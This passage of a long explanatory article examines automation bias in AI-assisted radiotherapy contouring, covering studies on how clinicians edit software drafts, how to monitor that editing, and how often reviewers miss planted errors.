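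After editing, 27% of the first oncologist's rectum contour received at least 50 Gy, compared with 20% of the reference contour. The beams had not changed, so the rectum itself received the same dose. The percentages differed because the edited contour enclosed a slightly different volume.

In the other test, the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, as a hospital would. Every plan met the hospital's dose criteria, and coverage of the planning target volume did not differ significantly. Arjmandi and colleagues conclude that replanning largely neutralises the differences between contours.

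That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers appear to have measured each plan's dose only inside the contours it was built for, which would leave out any part of the prostate outside them. A better test would measure the dose that the plan made for the edited contour gives to the reference target, much as the Essen researchers calculated the dose to missed bladder tissue.

### Did the oncologists decide the drafts were good enough?

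Arjmandi and colleagues offer automation bias and deliberate judgment as possible explanations for the lost accuracy. The oncologists may have noticed small errors in a draft but left them uncorrected because they judged that the difference would not matter to the patient. Research on other kinds of decision suggests that people sometimes knowingly adopt an algorithm's answer because it is adequate and saves time.

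The replanning results give some support to the idea that the oncologists knowingly left harmless errors, with the reservation above, but the sizes of the remaining errors count against it. For the edited prostate target, the 95th-percentile surface error averaged 8.3 mm for the first oncologist and 11.8 mm for the second, compared with 5.8 mm and 5.4 mm when they contoured unaided. The safety margins were typically 5 to 10 mm, and only 5 to 6 mm towards the rectum. An oncologist who was knowingly leaving harmless errors should not have left many that large, unless they lay where the dose was high anyway.

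The study cannot establish why the oncologists left a line unchanged, because the researchers did not record contouring times or ask them for their reasons. The researchers recommend interviews and tracking of decisions for future work. But two oncologists who leave the same line unchanged agree equally closely whether they accepted it knowingly or failed to notice that it was wrong, and in either case the hospital does not get two independent opinions.

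### What changed when hospitals introduced drafts

Experiments like these involve few clinicians, who know they are being studied. Hospital records cover many more patients under ordinary conditions. *Real-world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning-based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records of rectal cancer patients at a Beijing hospital that introduced contouring software in May 2018.

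They ran the same software on the old scans of 50 patients from before that date, whose contours oncologists had drawn unaided. This showed how closely the software's drafts matched contours drawn without them. They then compared drafts with approved contours for 50 later patients, whose oncologists had started from the drafts.

| Mean Dice score between draft and approved contour | Unaided | Edited from the draft |
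|---|---|---|
| Organs at risk | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Clinical target volume | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The approved organ contours were much closer to the AI drafts once oncologists could see those drafts. Senior oncologists reviewed the contours in both periods and departmental rounds confirmed them, but these checks did not undo the shift. The patient groups were similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position, and the scanning protocol and guidelines stayed the same. The oncologists' habits may still have changed over time for other reasons.

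The change for the target was too small to be statistically significant. The hospital had trained the software on its own data, and the drafts already matched the unaided targets well, which left less room for improvement. Oncologists may also check a target more carefully than an organ. Still, a shared draft can pull clinicians' targets closer together, as it clearly did at Birjand and Essen.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Experience of Implementing Deep Learning-Based Automatic Contouring in Breast Radiation Therapy Planning*, had used the same method in South Korea on a much larger scale. They studied 2,428 breast cancer patients, 369 of whom were treated before their hospital introduced the software in 2019. After its introduction, the approved contours of the heart, oesophagus, spinal cord and opposite breast were significantly closer to the drafts. Several lymph node targets also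 moved closer, but by less. The lungs were the exception among the organs, which Lee and colleagues attribute to inaccurate drafts. This suggests that staff still corrected some drafts when they were poor enough.

Lee and colleagues see the general shift as a sign of growing reliance on the software and warn about automation bias. Wang and colleagues describe it more favourably, as guidance for the oncologists. The records fit both descriptions because they contain no independent reference for judging accuracy. If the drafts were more accurate than the unaided contours, moving towards them was an improvement.

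### A reference that may have started as a draft

Wang and colleagues tried to measure accuracy in a separate comparison of 21 cases. Six oncologists worked in three pairs. For each case, one pair contoured by hand, another edited a draft from the original software, and the third edited one from a newer version that the hospital adopted in December 2024. No oncologist saw the same case twice, so memory could not affect the results. The pairs rotated through the three methods, which limits the effect of differences in skill.

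| | Unaided | Original software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: agreement within a pair | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Target: match with reference | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Organs: agreement within a pair | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Organs: match with reference | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average time | 41 minutes | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |

These mean Dice scores appear to show that the drafts made the oncologists more consistent and more accurate, but the gain in accuracy depends on where the reference came from. Wang and colleagues describe the reference as an expert consensus, but they used the hospital's final treatment contours. Since May 2018, those contours have started as drafts from the hospital's software. The researchers do not say when the 21 patients were treated. If most were treated after that date, the assisted oncologists and the reference had similar starting points,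 and the assisted oncologists' scores would be too high.

The bladder scores are tentative evidence for this. Two unaided oncologists' contours matched each other at 0.96. If their errors were unrelated, each contour would typically match the true bladder at about 0.97, so even a perfect contour should match a typical hand-drawn reference at only about 0.97. But the assisted contours matched the reference at 0.98 with the original software and 0.99 with the newer version. These higher scores are not proof, because the hospital's several rounds of review could have made the reference more precise than one oncologist's drawing.

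The choice of reference can change a score by more than the gains in the Beijing comparison, which were 0.02 to 0.03 for the target and 0.05 to 0.07 for the organs. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of the neck vertebrae on 76 images against two sets of labels. The mean Dice score was 0.897 against experts' labels and 0.973 against labels made by a similar model, a difference of nearly 0.08. The neck study scored raw outlines rather than edited ones, so the effect in Beijing could well be smaller.

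*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* also reports a drop, in a study where people did use AI help. The help raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when measured against the original labels, but by only 2.4 points against an independent reference. The second figure covers only the 27 unambiguous cases out of 50, so the choice of cases may explain part of the drop.

Two senior oncologists in Beijing also rated the finished contours without knowing how each had been made. They gave 125 of the 126 sets at least 4 out of 5, meaning they needed minor edits at most. These ratings do not depend on the reference contours and suggest that the assisted contours were clinically acceptable. But the unaided contours were acceptable too, so the ratings cannot confirm that assistance improved accuracy. Treatment dates for the 21 patients would show which reference contours could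 have started as AI drafts, and a panel that had never seen a draft could redraw those contours.

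## What the size of an edit can and cannot show

Reference contours take so much expert time that few hospitals have them for ordinary patients. But hospitals have the draft and the approved contour for every patient, and a short script can measure the difference between them. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments they must keep monitoring contouring software after introducing it, and the size of the edits is the easiest thing to monitor. However, edits can be small either because the drafts are good or because reviewers have stopped checking them.

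### Three factors behind one number

A reviewer can correct an error only if she notices it, and even then she may correct only part of it. Averaged over many errors,

average edit = draft error × chance of noticing × fraction corrected.

Whatever she doesn't correct stays in the approved contour, so the residual share from the Essen experiment is 1 minus the product of the last two factors. A residual share of 0.70 means that this product was 0.30.

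Very different reviews can produce the same average edit, as these invented figures show.

| | Draft error | Chance of noticing | Fraction corrected | Average edit | Average error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good draft, careful check | 2 mm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Poor draft, hardly any check | 9 mm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 mm | 7.4 mm |
| Poor draft, strong anchoring | 9 mm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 mm | 7.4 mm |

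Counting the edits as well as measuring them helps a little. Out of 100 errors, the reviewer who hardly checks edits 20, by 8.1 mm each, and the careful reviewer edits 90, by 1.8 mm each, so a hospital could tell these two apart. But the anchored reviewer also makes 90 edits of 1.8 mm. Her edits look the same as the careful reviewer's, although her approved contours are still more than 7 mm off.

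The formula is a simplification. Large errors should be easier to notice, so physicians ought to scrutinize poor drafts more closely and make larger edits. At Essen, though, the physicians' scrutiny hardly increased with the size of the error.

A fall in the average edit over time also doesn't show whether the drafts improved or the reviewers began missing more errors. Suppose the drafts at a hospital are 4 mm off and reviewers remove half of the error, so that the average edit and the remaining error are both 2 mm. If a software update halves the draft error, the average edit and the remaining error both fall to 1 mm. If the software stays the same but reviewers notice half as many errors, the average edit also falls to 1 mm, but the remaining error rises to 3 mm.

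### Edits that don't correct anything

The formula also assumes that every edit moves the line towards the right place. An early study of routine practice found many that did not. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* (Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2020) compared drafts with approved contours for 103 head and neck patients in Groningen, the Netherlands. The study matched each organ's surface across patients and calculated the median and spread of the edits at every point.

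A small median edit with a small spread suggests that staff generally accept the draft. A large median with a small spread suggests that the software makes the same mistake every time, which its developers may be able to fix. A small median with a large spread could mean that the software fails occasionally or that staff disagree about where the edge of the structure is.

The median edit was under 2 mm for every organ, and most edits made the contour larger. Some of the biggest changes had little to do with misread anatomy. On the spinal cord, staff moved more than a third of the surface points by at least 10 mm, mainly at the lower end. The software had learned to end the contour at a particular vertebra, while staff often outlined the cord along the whole length of the scan.

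Other edits moved the contour further from the guidelines. Staff extended the contours of some swallowing muscles too far forward, and in some patients they included the lips in the contour of the cheek lining. If a hospital measured vigilance by the size of edits, edits like these would make the reviewer look more vigilant.

Edit size may not match the reviewer's opinion of the draft. Cha, Elguindi and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical implementation of deep learning contour autosegmentation for prostate radiotherapy*, measured edits for 173 patients and asked physicians to rate the drafts. Physicians returned ratings for 43 patients and judged that 14 of those drafts needed major, clinically significant changes. Edit size was unrelated to the ratings and only weakly related to the time physicians spent contouring. With so few ratings on a three-point scale, Cha and colleagues could have missed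 a modest relationship between edit size and ratings, but a strong one should have been visible.

### Editing falls at Imperial College

Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust in London, introduced drafts from a commercial program, MVision, and tracked how much its staff changed them. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, report on 1,255 patients over 18 months. About 40 people did the contouring, including oncologists, dosimetrists and physicists. Every two months, a script calculated the surface Dice score between the draft and approved contours, at a 3 mm tolerance, and counted the contours that staff had left unchanged.

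The share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the mean surface Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Some of this change was unrelated to vigilance. After two months, the hospital changed its definition of the femoral head to match the software's. It later set the software to draw the spinal cord 1 mm larger, and the vendor improved a heart contour that had stopped too low.

Mason and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those three structures. The mean surface Dice score was similar throughout the 18 months, but the share of unedited contours still rose, from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. A surface Dice score with a 3 mm tolerance ignores changes smaller than 3 mm. The edits that disappeared were probably too small, or covered too little of the surface, to affect the mean score.

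The staff said that the drafts followed the guidelines closely and had made local practice more standardised. They also said that they had stopped adjusting contours where a change would not affect the treatment plan. The flat surface Dice score fits both explanations, because staff who stop making unimportant changes would mostly drop small ones. It would also fit staff who had stopped looking closely enough to notice small errors.

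Mason and colleagues write that they do not know whether the change reflected automation bias or a conscious decision, and that it was probably both. They had no unaided contours from the same period and did not analyse individual users or the effect on dose.

Editing fell after roughly the first two months and then levelled off, with about 40% of contours unedited. This is weak evidence against a steady loss of vigilance among staff, which should have kept the unedited share rising. But the plateau doesn't rule out automation bias, because people can also learn to trust software within a few weeks and then stay at that level of trust.

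A change in the mix of patients may also have contributed to the fall in editing. From the fourth of the nine two-month periods, the hospital used different software for simple prostate cases, and these patients dropped out of the audit. They would have needed bladder and rectum contours, which staff edited far more often than most. Their absence would raise the average share of unedited contours even if staff edited the same way as before. But it cannot explain the early fall in editing, which happened before they left.

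An average can hide a lot, as the results for individual organs show. Because an unedited contour has a surface Dice score of exactly 1, the audit's figures also allow a rough estimate of the average score among the contours that staff edited.

| Organ | Share left unedited | Mean surface Dice, all contours | Estimated mean, edited contours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 15% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
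| Kidney | 69% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Rectum | 10% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Small bowel | 38% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The bladder and the kidney have the same mean score, but staff edited most bladder contours slightly and left most kidney contours unchanged. When they did edit a kidney contour, they changed more of its surface than they did for the bladder. For the small bowel, they left more than a third of the drafts unchanged and heavily revised many of the others. Either the quality of the software's drafts varies widely between patients, or only some reviewers check the bowel.

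Case mix also affected individual organs. Editing of the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves near the shoulder, fell because staff began outlining it for treatments in which precision mattered less. Editing of the main airways near the lungs also fell, and Mason and colleagues suggest automation bias could be responsible, but they had only 27 of these contours.

### What a control chart can catch

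An audit of averages may miss a single badly wrong draft. Control charts, which factories have long used to spot faults, are better suited to catching one. The user plots each new measurement in order on a chart with a line at the usual average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, only about 3 in 1,000 will fall outside the limits by chance, so any that do are worth investigating.

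Suppose the Dice score between the draft and approved contours for some organ averages 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chart's lower limit is 0.95 − 3 × 0.02, or 0.89. If a reviewer's edits to one patient's draft lower the score to 0.85, the chart flags that patient, and someone can find out whether the software failed or the reviewer made an unusual choice.

*Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) applied this method to 500 head and neck patients. It measured the Dice score and added path length, which is the length of new line a person has to draw to turn the draft into the approved contour. The share of contours that the charts flagged ranged from 1.0% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve.

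Those rates are well above 3 in 1,000. Many of the flags had identifiable causes, such as patients in unexpected positions, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who disliked the software's style. Brouwer and colleagues found that edit sizes are often far from normally distributed, which would also produce extra flags, even without a special cause.

The same chart cannot flag too little editing. In the example above, the upper limit is 0.95 + 0.06, or 1.01, but a Dice score cannot exceed 1, so a reviewer could approve every draft unchanged and no score would cross a limit.

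Nealon and colleagues therefore also plotted moving means, which average several consecutive patients. Averaging reduces random variation, so the limits can be tighter. For an average of 25 patients, the standard deviation falls from 0.02 to 0.02 ÷ √25, or 0.004, and the upper limit becomes 0.962. If a dosimetrist began to edit less and the average rose to 0.97, it would exceed this limit and be flagged.

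Nealon and colleagues made 150 such charts for five dosimetrists, and 27 (18%) showed a decline in editing. They call this a possible sign of automation bias. The total matches one chart for each combination of 15 organs, two measures and five people. If they counted this way, one change of habit could appear in two charts, or in more if it affected several organs. Random drift would also produce about as many increases as declines, so the 27 declines are stronger evidence of a real change if far fewer charts showed an increase.

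Mason and colleagues found no substantial change at Imperial after the first few months. They suggest that their results may differ from Nealon's because the drafts at Imperial needed only minor editing.

A moving mean can show that a reviewer is editing less, but it cannot identify the errors she missed. If a draft leaves out a loop of bowel and the reviewer adds it, the Dice score falls and the chart may flag the case. If she overlooks the omission, the score is 1, meaning perfect agreement. The audit at Imperial has the same limit. In one two-month period, its script picked out five of 11 patients for whom the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus, and it could do so because staff had corrected those drafts.

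### Less editing than at the start, and then much more

Before a hospital starts using contouring software, its staff test it on local patients. This stage, called commissioning, provides a baseline for later editing. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues compared routine work at a cancer centre in Cyprus with this baseline. Their pilot covered more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. Four radiation therapists had outlined the patients' organs at risk by editing the software's drafts.

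For 13 of 14 structures, the therapists changed the drafts less in routine work than staff had during commissioning. For the brain, one therapist made corrections similar to those at commissioning and the other three made fewer. People testing software look for faults and may correct trivial ones they would leave in ordinary practice, so the amount of editing at commissioning is not necessarily the right amount.

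In July 2024, the researchers showed the therapists their interim results. Over the next ten days, one therapist's average surface Dice score against the draft fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning that the share of the surface this therapist moved beyond the tolerance rose from 5% to 34%.

The software is unlikely to have become that much worse in ten days, so the change almost certainly came from the therapist. This is the clearest evidence in these monitoring studies that the size of an edit can depend on the reviewer's behaviour as well as on the draft. Doolan and colleagues interpret the change as a reduction in automation bias.

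It may have been, but the researchers had no reference contours to show that the heavier edits were better. Someone who has just learned that colleagues edit more may start changing lines that were fine. One therapist also cannot have contoured many patients in ten days, so a few unusual patients could shift the average. Two of the six authors work for Inpictura, which makes the monitoring software, AIQUALIS, and has an interest in showing that monitoring can detect and reduce automation bias. An independent team should repeat the pilot on a larger scale.

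A study in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book followed software that contours head and neck organs for 33 months and found that the approved contours stayed close to the drafts. Outliers made up less than 2% of contours for most structures. The researchers present this as evidence that the software performed well, but Doolan and colleagues would see a rise in such agreement as a warning. Without a reference contour, either interpretation could be right.

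### Reviewers who edit differently

If several people edit drafts from the same software, differences between their edits should reveal something about the reviewers, provided they see similar patients. Brouwer and colleagues found that one of three therapists in Groningen made slightly more variable edits than the other two, but drew no firm conclusion because each had worked on different patients. Nealon and colleagues found that one dosimetrist edited more than the others on every organ. Such a consistent difference is harder to attribute to the patients, but it does not show which dosimetrist was right.

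Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, also asked colleagues to judge the edited contours. They measured how much five therapists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had edited drafts of four structures in 195 head and neck patients. For each therapist and structure, the researchers picked the contours with the smallest, median and largest edits. All five therapists then judged whether each contour was clinically acceptable, without knowing who had edited it. A therapist's score for a structure could range from 0 to 3.

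One therapist edited the left parotid gland significantly less than the others and received the lowest score for that gland, 2.2. Another edited the oral cavity more heavily than the others and also scored only 2.2. The lowest score overall, 1.8, went to a therapist whose edits to a gland under the jaw varied widely from place to place. The highest-rated therapist scored at least 2.8 on every structure.

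Simões and colleagues conclude that both very light and very heavy editing were associated with less acceptable contours. But each score is based on only three contours. A single contour that every colleague rejected would lower a perfect score to 2, so one poor contour could explain either result. One judge was also consistently harsher than the others. Two of the authors work for Inpictura, as in the Cyprus study.

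Experience makes the size of an edit even harder to interpret. In *BAT-RM* (Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues, 2026), 13 oncologists in Bangladesh each contoured 100 cervical cancer cases twice, once by hand and once from an AI draft, at least four weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the volume that a contour shares with the reference by the total volume the two cover. The drafts alone scored 0.947 on this measure, which is stricter than the Dice score.

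| | Juniors (under 10 years) | Seniors (10–19 years) | Experts (20 years or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices edited per case | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy, unaided | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, edited | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Minutes per case, unaided | 152 | 94 | 49 |
| Minutes per case, editing | 29 | 18 | 12 |

The experts edited the fewest slices and produced the most accurate contours. They spent 12 minutes on each case, or roughly 6 to 9 seconds per slice for a typical scan, so they had time to look at far more slices than they changed. Judging by edit counts alone would make them look like the least careful group.

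These figures need caution because they are not quite consistent. Oncologists left between 31% and 70% of cases unedited, depending on their experience, and the 70% presumably refers to the experts. Even if the experts left the best 70% of the drafts alone and made the other 30% perfect, their average score could have reached only about 0.97, because the drafts' scores varied so little between cases. Ahmed and colleagues report an average of 0.986. Perhaps their count missed some of the edits, or an edit on one slice also changed the neighbouring slices.

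### What to record beside the edit

Arjmandi and colleagues note that the frequency of manual corrections can reveal a decline in performance caused by either the software or its users. To find out which, a hospital needs to measure the factors in the formula separately.

A hospital can measure draft error by running the software on a fixed set of test scans and comparing the drafts with reference contours from people who have never seen them. Repeating this after every update shows whether the drafts have changed. If edits shrink while the error on the test scans stays the same, better drafts are not the reason. The test set will slowly go out of date as scanners and patients change, and Arjmandi and colleagues recommend updated benchmark data. The hospital could keep the original scans for comparison over time and add new ones each year.

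After the Beijing hospital switched to the newer software, the mean Dice score between draft and approved contour rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for the target and from 0.88 to 0.95 for the organs. The average rate of drafts outside Wang and colleagues' control limits, set at three standard deviations, fell from 3.3% to 0.6%. Oncologists made the approved contours by editing the drafts, so greater reliance on the software could have improved all of these figures.

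Wang and colleagues had separate evidence, however, from two senior oncologists who rated unedited drafts of 21 cases without knowing which version had made them. The average rating rose from 3.3 to 4.0 out of 5, and the number of drafts that needed at most minor edits rose from 6 to 20. The drafts had clearly improved, but the ratings cannot show whether that explains all of the fall in editing.

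Review time helps to distinguish a reviewer who looked carefully and found nothing from one who never looked. The size of the edits is a poor substitute, because Cha and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to review time. In the Beijing experiment, the oncologists took only 15% less time to revise the organ contours with the newer software (6.8 minutes instead of 8.0). In routine cases, the gap between drafts and approved organ contours had fallen by more than half. The cases were different, but the comparison suggests that reviewers spend much of their time looking rather than drawing.

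Total review time for a case can still hide slices the reviewer skipped, like the interpolated lines that physicians in Toulouse looked at for 0.6 seconds, so time on each slice is more informative. The software should also discount idle time, since an open window doesn't mean anyone is looking at it. Ahmed and colleagues excluded and repeated any session with more than five idle minutes.

Unaided contours show what reviewers would have drawn without the draft. In Beijing, the original software's organ drafts were much closer to oncologists' edited versions than to the contours oncologists had drawn unaided for earlier patients. A hospital that looked only at the edits would have underestimated the disagreement between its software and its oncologists by about 40%. Wang and colleagues did not run the newer software on the earlier patients' scans, which would have helped show how much of the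 later fall in editing came from better drafts.

The three records are most useful together. The table shows how each would typically change under four possible causes of a fall in editing, assuming the mix of patients stays the same.

| Why editing fell | Draft error on test scans | Review time | Gap between draft and unaided contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software improved | Falls | Falls | Falls |
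| Reviewers check less | Same | Falls | Same |
| Reviewers notice errors but correct less of them | Same | Little change | Same |
| Reviewers have adopted the software's drawing style | Same | Falls | Falls |

The staff at Imperial attributed the fall in editing partly to standardisation, the explanation in the last row. If they were right, their unaided contours should also have moved towards the software's drafts. Their other explanation was that they had stopped making changes that did not affect treatment. That could fit either of the two middle rows, and a hospital would also need to know whether the uncorrected errors affected the dose.

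Old scans can provide only a baseline, because contouring habits change. A current figure requires some reviewers to contour a few patients by hand each year. If the average gap between draft and unaided contour has a standard deviation of 2 mm across patients, 25 patients are enough to estimate the mean gap to within about 0.8 mm. Mason and colleagues already suggest periodic manual contouring to protect against automation bias. If the hospital also ran the software on those scans and hid the drafts until the reviewer had finished, it could use the same manual contours to measure the gap.

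## Which errors reviewers miss as drafts improve

Edits record only the errors that someone corrected. Tests using contours or treatment plans with known errors can also show which errors were missed. In most of these tests, a single check misses roughly a third to a half of the errors, though few of the tests use contours. Better software makes errors rarer, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

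### How machine errors differ from human ones

Reviewers tend to look twice at a jagged or lopsided contour, but contouring software usually draws smooth, plausible ones, even where it is wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that this makes some errors hard to detect. Clinicians also have more practice at spotting human mistakes than software mistakes. The College lists common software errors, including those below. Most are visible on the scan if the reviewer looks in the right place.

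| Type of error | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | The spinal cord contour stops too early | The top and bottom ends of the organ |
| Confusion between similar tissues | The bowel contour leaves out gas and the wall beside it | The bowel wall, with display settings that separate gas from fat |
| A tumour pushes an organ out of place | The oesophagus beside a chest tumour | The slices around the tumour |
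| Metal in the body | A hip replacement or dental work distorts the image | The tissue near the metal |
| Unusual anatomy | A horseshoe kidney, or bowel after surgery | The scan and the patient's surgical history |
| Processing fault | Missing slices or holes in a contour | Every slice, and a side view |

Some errors do not show on the planning CT scan. At the Beijing hospital, Wang and colleagues examined why some rectal cancer drafts were so far from the approved contours. The software, trained only on CT scans, had mislabeled a pelvic floor muscle as diseased lymph nodes, an error that an MRI scan could have ruled out. Oncologists also extended the target to the lymph nodes along the aorta when other imaging suggested that the cancer had spread further, but the software did not. A reviewer who had not read the patient's other results could study every slice of the CT scan and still approve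 a target without those nodes.

In Beijing, the software also confused neighbouring structures. It outlined an enlarged prostate as part of the bladder, mixed up the small intestine and the colon, and labelled muscles beside the colon as colon. It did worse on patients who were too frail to lie face down, the usual position for this treatment, and on patients whose bladders had not filled properly.

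Software often does worse on patients who differ from most of those in its training data. In ESTRO's 2025 congress report, one model's oral cavity contours had a surface Dice score of 0.83 in patients without metal artefacts on their scans and 0.78 in patients with them. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) cites a multicentre study in which contours of the trachea and oesophagus were less accurate in people with lung cancer than in people without it.

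The Royal College distinguishes between an organ that the software draws badly in most patients and a failure that affects one patient or a few slices. Staff will probably notice a badly drawn organ when they test the software before clinical use, but they may never see an occasional failure. The College recommends testing at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol. Wang and colleagues report that the Beijing hospital's original software failed on an average of 3.30% of contours, and its newer software on 0.64%. If an organ's contours fail at the original software's rate, 20 cases have a 49% chance of including at least one failure. At the newer software's rate, the chance is 12%. Staff who adopt better software will therefore have seen fewer examples of how it fails.

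### Tests with known errors

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, placed errors directly in contours while testing the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated contouring and planning program meant for hospitals with few resources. They deleted ten slices from one cervical cancer target and one whole side from another. They told participants only that their task was to evaluate how usable the program was.

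The first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours and found one of the two errors. The researchers then fixed a bug that had stopped the program from reporting edits to the contours. Three more physicists reviewed five sets each, including one set with the missing slices, and none of the three noticed. Overall, the physicists missed four of five errors.

These physicists did not normally review targets, and some said they felt uncomfortable questioning a physician's judgment. They also had to read the contours in a long PDF instead of their usual software. The result is a reason not to assign the check to people unsuited to it, but an oncologist using familiar software might do much better.

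In *Know your model*, a 2026 ESTRO abstract, Nicholson, Rangaswamy and colleagues report a test of regular users of contouring software in Dublin, three years after its introduction. A local working group first compared 4,291 organ contours from before and after the software arrived, to learn where it went wrong. Ten radiation therapists and oncologists then each classified ten unedited contours as correct, meaning local practice should change; consistently wrong; randomly wrong; or needing only minor changes.

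The Dublin users chose the correct category 57% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They recognised 50% of the consistent errors and 65% of the gross random ones, which the working group defined as errors that changed the dose by more than 10 Gy. A user who saw that a contour was wrong but chose the wrong category would count as missing the error, so the true miss rates may be lower.

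The users did worse on errors they had met many times. The Royal College describes a similar problem, which it calls review fatigue, where users get used to the software and may stop reporting an error that slowly becomes more common. Training seemed to help in Dublin. Users recognised 83% of the consistent errors in spinal cord contours, which a local training campaign had covered, and 17% in parotid contours, which it had not. The figures for single organs are very uncertain because there were only 100 ratings spread over 13 organs.

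In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had five physicists in Houston review 20 automatically generated prostate plans. In four of the plans, the researchers had entered a safety margin of 3 mm instead of the standard 4 to 6 mm, which made the planning target volume too small. The plans still met their dose goals because the software measured the dose inside this smaller volume. When the dose was measured in the correct volume, the median minimum dose to 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the goal of 57 Gy.

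Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also wrongly flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans. The one who flagged 14 could hardly tell correct plans from faulty ones. Including "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the structure's name for half of the plans made no difference.

The physicists were better at detecting wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80%, but it appears to be about 70%, since four of the five physicists found the error in the first ten plans and three found the one in the second ten.

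Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) described an earlier test of the same program in *Development and validation of a checklist*. They gave reviewers ten automatic plans each, half of which contained a serious error. Without a checklist, eight physicists missed 13 of 40 errors and eight trainees missed 19 of 40. Half of the physicists and all of the trainees missed an error in one plan where the target did not cover what the prescription called for. Reviewers were best at finding errors that the program's own report displayed clearly, such as a misplaced reference point, whereas they had to understand the anatomy to notice the wrong target.

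Many hospitals also hold weekly peer-review meetings, known as chart rounds, where physicians review each other's plans. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted plans with simulated errors into these meetings in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, and the physicians detected 55% of the clinically significant problems. Detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, as more physicians learned that the study was under way, so the rate under normal conditions may be closer to 33%. Physicians have only about 2.7 minutes per case on average, according to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*.

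| What the reviewers checked | Reviewers | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with parts deleted | 4 physicists | 4 of 5 |
| Unedited organ contours with gross errors | 10 regular users | 35% |
| Planning target volumes with the wrong margin | 5 physicists | 8 of 20 |
| Automatic plans, no checklist | 8 physicists | 13 of 40 |
| Automatic plans, no checklist | 8 trainees | 19 of 40 |
| Plans at chart rounds | Physicians as a group | 45% |

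Hospitals most need to know how often oncologists miss serious errors when they edit drafts in their usual software, but none of these tests measured this.

Patients are also safer than any one of these rates implies, because each plan goes through several checks. Nealon and colleagues cite research in which physicists' plan reviews alone caught 63% of errors, while all the checks together caught 97%. But several checks can miss the same error if each reviewer sees the same plausible contour. *Near-miss Event in Lung Cancer Radiation Therapy Because of a Random Outlier* (Cilla, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a lung cancer target that mistakenly included a stray piece. The error passed peer review, and staff found it only when they verified the dose before treatment.

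Records of ordinary peer review can't show what share of errors reviewers miss. Healio's *More than a quarter of radiotherapy treatment plans change following peer review* (2025) reports recommendations for major changes in more than 10% of cases, so reviewers clearly catch some problems. But experts who re-examined contours from TOPGEAR, a stomach cancer trial, found errors even in cases that had passed the trial's quality review, according to an abstract from ESTRO's 2026 congress.

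### Radiologists with a wrong AI beside them

A mammography study tests more directly how AI mistakes affect experts. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark and 14 healthy cases that it marked as suspicious.

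Readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without AI, but 39% when they worked with it. Every reader worked without AI first, but remembering the cases should have improved the second reading, so memory can't easily explain the drop.

Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. The difference seems too small to explain such a large loss by itself. Perhaps the readers also looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

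False alarms did not have the same effect. Of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an editorial's interpretation that experienced readers judged the false prompts well but were misled when the AI marked nothing. If the same is true of contouring, clinicians should find it easier to delete a stray piece of contour than to notice a loop of bowel with no line around it.

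Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of expertise less accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports another experiment, in which researchers manipulated the AI's advice and junior radiologists made a biased decision in 41.7% of the manipulated cases. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut this to 20.0%, but senior radiologists still erred in about one in six.

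### People miss more of what they rarely find

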